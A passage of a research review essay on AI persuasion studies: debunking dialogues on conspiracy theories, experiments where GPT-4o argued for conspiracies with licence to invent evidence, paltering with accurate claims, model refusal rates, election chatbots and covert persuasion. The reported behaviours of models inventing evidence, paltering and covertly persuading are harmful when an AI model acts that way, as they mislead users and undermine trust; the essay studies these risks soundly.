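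Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to help with health theories, by making people feel less judged or by making the source seem more objective. Instead, participants who thought they were talking to a person changed their beliefs more. They also rated their partner as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about 4 of the 6 points between the groups. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and people who have just lost an argument to a chatbot may be more inclined to call it biased. The style of the messages may also have mattered. In both groups, a second AI rewrote the replies to sound human, with instructions to cut compliments and add small language errors, which may seem stranger from a chatbot than from a journalist in training.

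The two studies had different results on whether a human label helps, but neither found that the AI label gave the dialogue an advantage. Deference to machines is therefore a poor explanation of the effect. The source may still matter, though. In *Just the Facts*, the instructions that disclosed the AI's persuasive aim still described it as "neutral and non-judgmental", so that condition didn't really remove the appearance of neutrality.

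In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether AI is less persuasive when people are told it is biased. They studied 2,144 Americans with economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced how much the conversation corrected their misconceptions by 28%, with an interval from 16% to 40%. Those who read it also wrote more and argued more. The study didn't cover conspiracy theories, but it is the best evidence that a reputation for neutrality contributes to AI persuasion. The contribution seems limited, since nearly three-quarters of the effect remained.

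### Reflection without new facts

Meyer and colleagues tested a "street epistemologist" chatbot that lowered belief by asking questions, which is puzzling if evidence is what matters. The chatbot is based on the idea that people overestimate how well they can explain things and lose confidence when they try. The researchers chose theories that participants believed with some reservations, aiming for about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

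*Just the Facts* indirectly tests how much reflection alone lowers belief. Some participants first rated their belief before writing out their reasons for it, so their total fall included any effect of writing as well as that of the dialogue. If writing substantially lowered belief, their fall should have been larger than that of participants who wrote first, as was usual. It was 10.3 points, against 10.9. The comparison could have missed a small effect, but reflection is unlikely to explain much of the debunking dialogue's effect.

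Reflection did not detectably change the beliefs of the most conspiracy-minded participants, whereas the 2024 dialogue did. However, neither team compared the two methods directly, and their scales and samples differ. One advantage of asking questions is that a chatbot that offers no facts can't mislead anyone with a false one. But the questioning also weakened ordinary beliefs about food, so it may be no better at leaving true beliefs alone.

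### What the results mean for motivated reasoning

Costello and his co-authors argue that many believers are more responsive to evidence than is usually thought, and that conspiracy theories survive because people rarely meet relevant, specific counterevidence. The no-facts result supports the first claim, as does a comparison based on the accuracy of the theories. Among people whose theories an AI fact-checker labelled false or mostly false, the full dialogue in Study 1 lowered belief by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 across the whole sample, while the no-facts version did no better than usual. One would expect this pattern if people were responding to the strength of the case against their theory.

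The claim that the evidence was new to participants is much less secure, because nobody measured whether they had met the AI's particular arguments before. If novelty explained the effect, people who had already heard many counterarguments should have changed their beliefs less, but they didn't. The authors reply that the arguments people come across in daily life are usually generic, so someone who has heard many of them may not have heard good ones. That's plausible, but then people who thought the earlier arguments were weak should have changed their beliefs the most when they heard better ones. They changed them less, by 9.4 points compared with 16.4 among those who thought better of the earlier arguments. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people discount whatever they hear.

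Motivated reasoning includes avoiding contrary evidence, and the experiments remove that opportunity by paying participants to read it. The results therefore count only against the strong version of the view, which the authors target, that believers judge evidence too unfairly to be persuaded by it. The experiments don't test whether believers avoid contrary evidence when they choose what to read. Someone who never clicks on rebuttals, but would revise their belief after reading a good one, would behave exactly as the participants did.

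Milder bias in judging evidence also remains possible, because there is no benchmark for how far a fair-minded person should have moved. In Study 2's full dialogue, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If those ratings are treated as probabilities, the odds in favour of the theory fell from about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A fair-minded reader might well give a detailed rebuttal of a false theory more weight than that. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret the extra arguing in their experiment as a sign of partisan motivation, but it is also reasonable to be more sceptical of a source after learning that it may be biased.

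The averages also obscure a large group whose belief didn't weaken. Of the 1,058 people in Study 1's evidence-based conditions whose explanations the researchers coded, 474 (45%) ended with the same or a higher rating. They complained that the AI lacked depth, gave too little evidence or was biased, and a few said it had agreed with them when it had not. Better arguments might have persuaded some of them, but their explanations can't confirm this, because someone protecting a belief would also say that the evidence was thin.

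Another rival account is that people voice conspiracy theories mainly to signal loyalty to a group, and that truth matters less to them. *Just the Facts* links versions of this view to the scholars Hugo Mercier and Dan Williams. If it is right, beliefs shared by friends and family should be harder to shift. In Study 2, the full dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most. The single message had a smaller effect when many friends and relatives shared the belief (6.0 points) than when relatively few did (13.3 points). A similar gap appeared for theories that people considered important. The contrast between the dialogue and the message could be due to chance, but conversation may matter more for entrenched beliefs than the average suggests.

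Even the 7.3 points would not refute the signalling account, because participants talked privately to an AI, where conceding would not affect their standing with friends. Someone might rate a theory lower in an anonymous survey and still repeat it to friends that evening. Testing the account would require observing what people say in front of others who share the belief.

### Could a person do it?

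The authors infer that people might be about as effective as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. They see the AI's main advantage as its breadth of knowledge. Boissin and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that most people could produce so much information on the spot.

Some of the findings make debunking look easier. A debunker may not need unusual charm, a hidden agenda or even a conversation, because one well-aimed message produces most of the effect. Someone could spend an hour looking things up before replying to a cousin's email, or ask a chatbot to help. But arguing with a cousin is different from arguing with an anonymous partner in a survey. Family members may have more trust to draw on, but also more history, and losing an argument to one of them may be more embarrassing.

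The experiments with human labels can't show the net effect, because an AI wrote the arguments in all of them. A direct test would give human debunkers the evidence the AI assembled, let them present it in their own words, and compare their results with the chatbot's.

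## Experiments in which the AI argues for falsehoods or candidates

In the debunking trials, the AI nearly always had the better case to argue, so we can't tell from them whether people respond to good evidence or to anything that looks like it. One way to find out is to give the AI the worse case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this by having the AI argue for conspiracy theories, which they called "bunking". The first version of their paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, appeared in January with three experiments. The July version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, adds a fourth, bringing the total to 3,996 participants.

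### Bunking and debunking the undecided

The participants were American adults from an online survey marketplace. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A random half talked to an AI that argued for the theory, and the rest talked to one that argued against it. Undecided people allow a fairer comparison of the two, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs. In the first two experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence.

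| Model (January figures) | Participants | Rise after bunking, in points (95% interval) | Fall after debunking, in points (95% interval) | Average accuracy of claims out of 100, bunking and debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.7 (12.3 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.2 to 14.2) | 70 and 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 (10.4 to 13.5) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 77 and 89 |
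| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 818 | 4.8 (2.8 to 6.9) | 11.2 (9.0 to 13.5) | 90 and 91 |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories when it argued for them about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the altered one. In the most dramatic case Costello and colleagues describe, a participant's rating of the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99. After the conversation, the participant was calling for people to stand up to those in power.

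None of the experiments included a control group in which the AI didn't discuss the theory. Because participants were randomly assigned, the gap of about 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment is solid evidence of persuasion. It is less certain how much of the gap came from bunking and how much from debunking. If ratings would have fallen by a point or two anyway, as they did in the control groups of earlier trials, bunking was slightly stronger than it appears in the table and debunking slightly weaker.

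The relative effects of bunking and debunking also varied by subject. Among the 56 people in the first experiment who chose a theory about US election manipulation, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points, while belief fell by 5.6 points after debunking, a change that could have been due to chance. The group was small, but the result fits the election-denial trials, where debunking also had little effect.

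Participants liked the bunking AI better than the debunking AI. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it told them more that was new to them, and found it less adversarial. They thought the two were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but by more after bunking (0.51 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.37). The difference is small, and may have arisen because participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the debunking AI had to contradict them while the bunking AI could agree. Still, participants evidently didn't feel that the bunking AI had misled them.

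### Where truth had an advantage

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief than bunking did. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 8% in the bunking group. Part of this difference may be because average belief started at about 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

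A correction could undo the effects of bunking. After people in the bunking group had talked to the AI and rated their theory again, the researchers told them that it might have misled them. A second AI then rebutted the false claims, and participants rated the theory a third and last time. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about the ethics of the study, but less so about the world outside it, because the correction came within minutes, addressed the particular claims each person had just read, and followed an admission that the first AI might have lied. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would get no such admission or correction. The researchers also didn't measure beliefs again after the session, so it isn't known how long the effects of bunking would last without a correction.

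In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked as well as before, but the average effect of bunking fell to 4.8 points. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the AI did not really argue for the theory. Often it started out arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

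The results from the other 85% are less encouraging than the January version suggests. Costello and colleagues reported in that version that bunking was 67% less effective than in the second experiment even when the AI did argue for the theory, but their own averages don't fit that figure. For the overall rise to be 4.8 points, the conversations in which the AI complied must have raised belief by about 8 points, roughly two-thirds of the 11.9 points in the second experiment. The 67% appears to be the share of the effect that remained, not the reduction. Another comparison in the same paper put compliant bunking 3.2 points below debunking, which also implies an effect of about 8 points.

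So an AI limited to accurate statements could still mislead people. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by stressing a suspicious fact and leaving out its ordinary explanation. In the first two experiments, too, most of what the bunking AI wrote was accurate, according to an automated fact-check of some 95,700 claims. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the first, second and third experiments. The January scores may overstate the bunking AI's accuracy, because they covered every factual claim it made. For the July version, the researchers counted only specific, checkable claims that supported the AI's assigned side.

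In January the researchers described all three experiments as preregistered, but in July they explained that they had not registered the third separately and labelled its results exploratory. Its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people between experiments. Debunking worked equally well in all three, though, so a difference in samples is unlikely to explain why only bunking weakened.

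### Which models agree to argue

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 participants to newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory, so the January finding that a developer's safeguards do little to prevent bunking applies to GPT-4o but not to every model.

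This experiment also measured something slightly closer to behaviour. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five AI models scored how far each post supported the theory, without information about which conversation its writer had had. Debunking had the advantage on this measure too. But nobody published anything, so the posts, like the measures in the earlier trials, are evidence of what people say they would do.

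Costello also worked with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, on a broader test of refusals, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026). It tested whether models released in the second half of 2025 would argue for positions ranging from harmless opinions to serious violence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful positions. They refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, though earlier models had hardly ever refused these. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly everything, including the most harmful requests, and was much more compliant than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

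These tests measured whether a model would try to persuade, and for ethical reasons nobody tested the worst arguments on people. They show that refusal is achievable but can disappear with the next release or a change of settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90% of the plainly harmful requests on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for conspiracy theories, which would be a big change from GPT-5.1, but the two studies used different instructions, so the comparison is loose.

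### Arguing for candidates

Most political persuasion doesn't involve a claim that is simply true or false. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. Costello was sixth of its eight authors, and Pennycook and Rand were the senior authors.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot supporting one side or the other, and told the models to be respectful and stick to facts. In the United States, 2,306 people took part about two months before the 2024 presidential election. According to Cornell's account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points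 towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

The American chatbots produced shifts on a 100-point scale but seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study in *Nature*. They also point out that voters in a real campaign hear competing messages and can ignore a chatbot.

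The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The researchers used an AI to check the claims, and confirmed the pattern with politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Pennycook compares it to the common finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information, which would mean the models picked up the pattern from their training text. The models had been told to remain factual, an instruction that is easy to add and evidently helps, but can't guarantee accuracy.

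### What listeners respond to

Earlier experiments found that debunking weakens when the AI can't use facts, and the election researchers found that persuasion about candidates does too. But in the bunking experiments, GPT-4o with its safeguards removed made less accurate claims than the standard model and still debunked about as well, so accuracy alone can't explain why people are persuaded. They seem to respond to specific information that appears to answer their question, and most of them can't check it during a conversation.

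The best evidence on this comes from outside Costello's team. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders on British policy issues. Across thirteen groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages can't prove that adding claims causes persuasion, and in *Just the Facts* the share of specific facts in a conversation did not predict how much belief changed. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

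Asking a model for more claims may itself reduce accuracy. In an earlier study of almost 77,000 Britons, which Hackenburg and Rand worked on, instructions to use many facts made models more persuasive but less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%. According to Rand, a chatbot told to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones.

These findings are compatible with much of what Costello's group has argued about believers. People who change their minds after reading a detailed argument are responding to reasons, even if some of the reasons are bad. But the 2024 dialogues, in which a fact-checker rated nearly every sampled claim true, were accurate because of how that model handled those subjects, not because listeners rejected false claims. With a different model or instruction, the same willingness to update can make people's beliefs less accurate.

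### How much this matters outside the laboratory

Hackenburg and colleagues have partly answered whether a person could do as well as the AI, at least for policy arguments. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' performance. But when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much relevant material it can produce in a few minutes, much as Costello and colleagues had supposed.

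The same researchers measured real behaviour, which the conspiracy trials have not done. They gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The sums are small and the cause is popular, so we can't infer from this whether a former believer would leave a conspiracy group. But the result is evidence that AI can change more than survey answers.

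When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, the effect had hardly faded after two months. The two experiments differ in subject and interval, and people hear new arguments about policy all the time but may seldom think about the Moon landings. Even so, the lasting effect in the conspiracy experiment now looks unusual among studies of AI persuasion.

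An even bigger obstacle is getting people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

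The covert version could only work when the subject came up, so the amount of argument differed between the versions, but it is closer to how people actually use chatbots. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. By the same reasoning, these experiments probably also overstate the benefits of debunking dialogues, which are openly persuasive too.

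### Costello's position and the question of control

Costello remains optimistic about what people will do with good information. In a 2025 piece on vaccination in *Nature Medicine*, he argued that AI can make people's beliefs more accurate. The psychological basis for his optimism is the claim in *Just the Facts* that many believers will revise their views when they meet relevant counterevidence. But in the January version of the bunking paper, he and his co-authors warned that language models could become misinformation's "most tireless and effective emissaries". They wrote that if the designers of a search engine or a chatbot told it to mislead people, it would comply and probably succeed. They think developers can make models favour the truth, but only through deliberate choices backed by public oversight.

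These two positions are consistent, since both follow from the finding that people listen to evidence. But they also raise the question of who chooses the evidence, which depends first on what counts as a conspiracy theory. In the bunking experiments, an AI classifier decided this using the everyday sense of the term, and it accepted borderline cases. Participants named theories that included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute. The debunking AI was instructed to argue against whatever theory it received. That is harmless when the theory is that the Moon landings were faked, but on an open question it produces a one-sided case against a view that may be right. An official who wanted to suppress an accurate accusation could start by calling it a conspiracy theory. Requiring the AI to make accurate statements would reduce the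 harm but not prevent it, because a selective set of true statements can also mislead.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. By this distinction, debunking with an honest case is persuasion, while bunking with invented evidence is manipulation. Paltering is harder to classify, because every statement can hold up when checked even though the conclusion is false, and the reader usually can't know what has been left out.

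Vargiu and Nai ask who controls this capacity, and want regulation to cover how companies train and optimise their models as well as what the models output. They also want limits on political outreach and a duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Disclosure alone would probably do little, since participants in most of these experiments already knew they were talking to one. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign could use the best model, its maker could still favour some campaigns through its power to decide which positions the model will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is a welcome use of the same power.

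Public suspicion offers some protection against persuasion by chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people about a chatbot's bias made it less persuasive. But that chatbot was correcting economic misconceptions, so the warning made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. A politician who dislikes what an accurate chatbot says can give the same warning.
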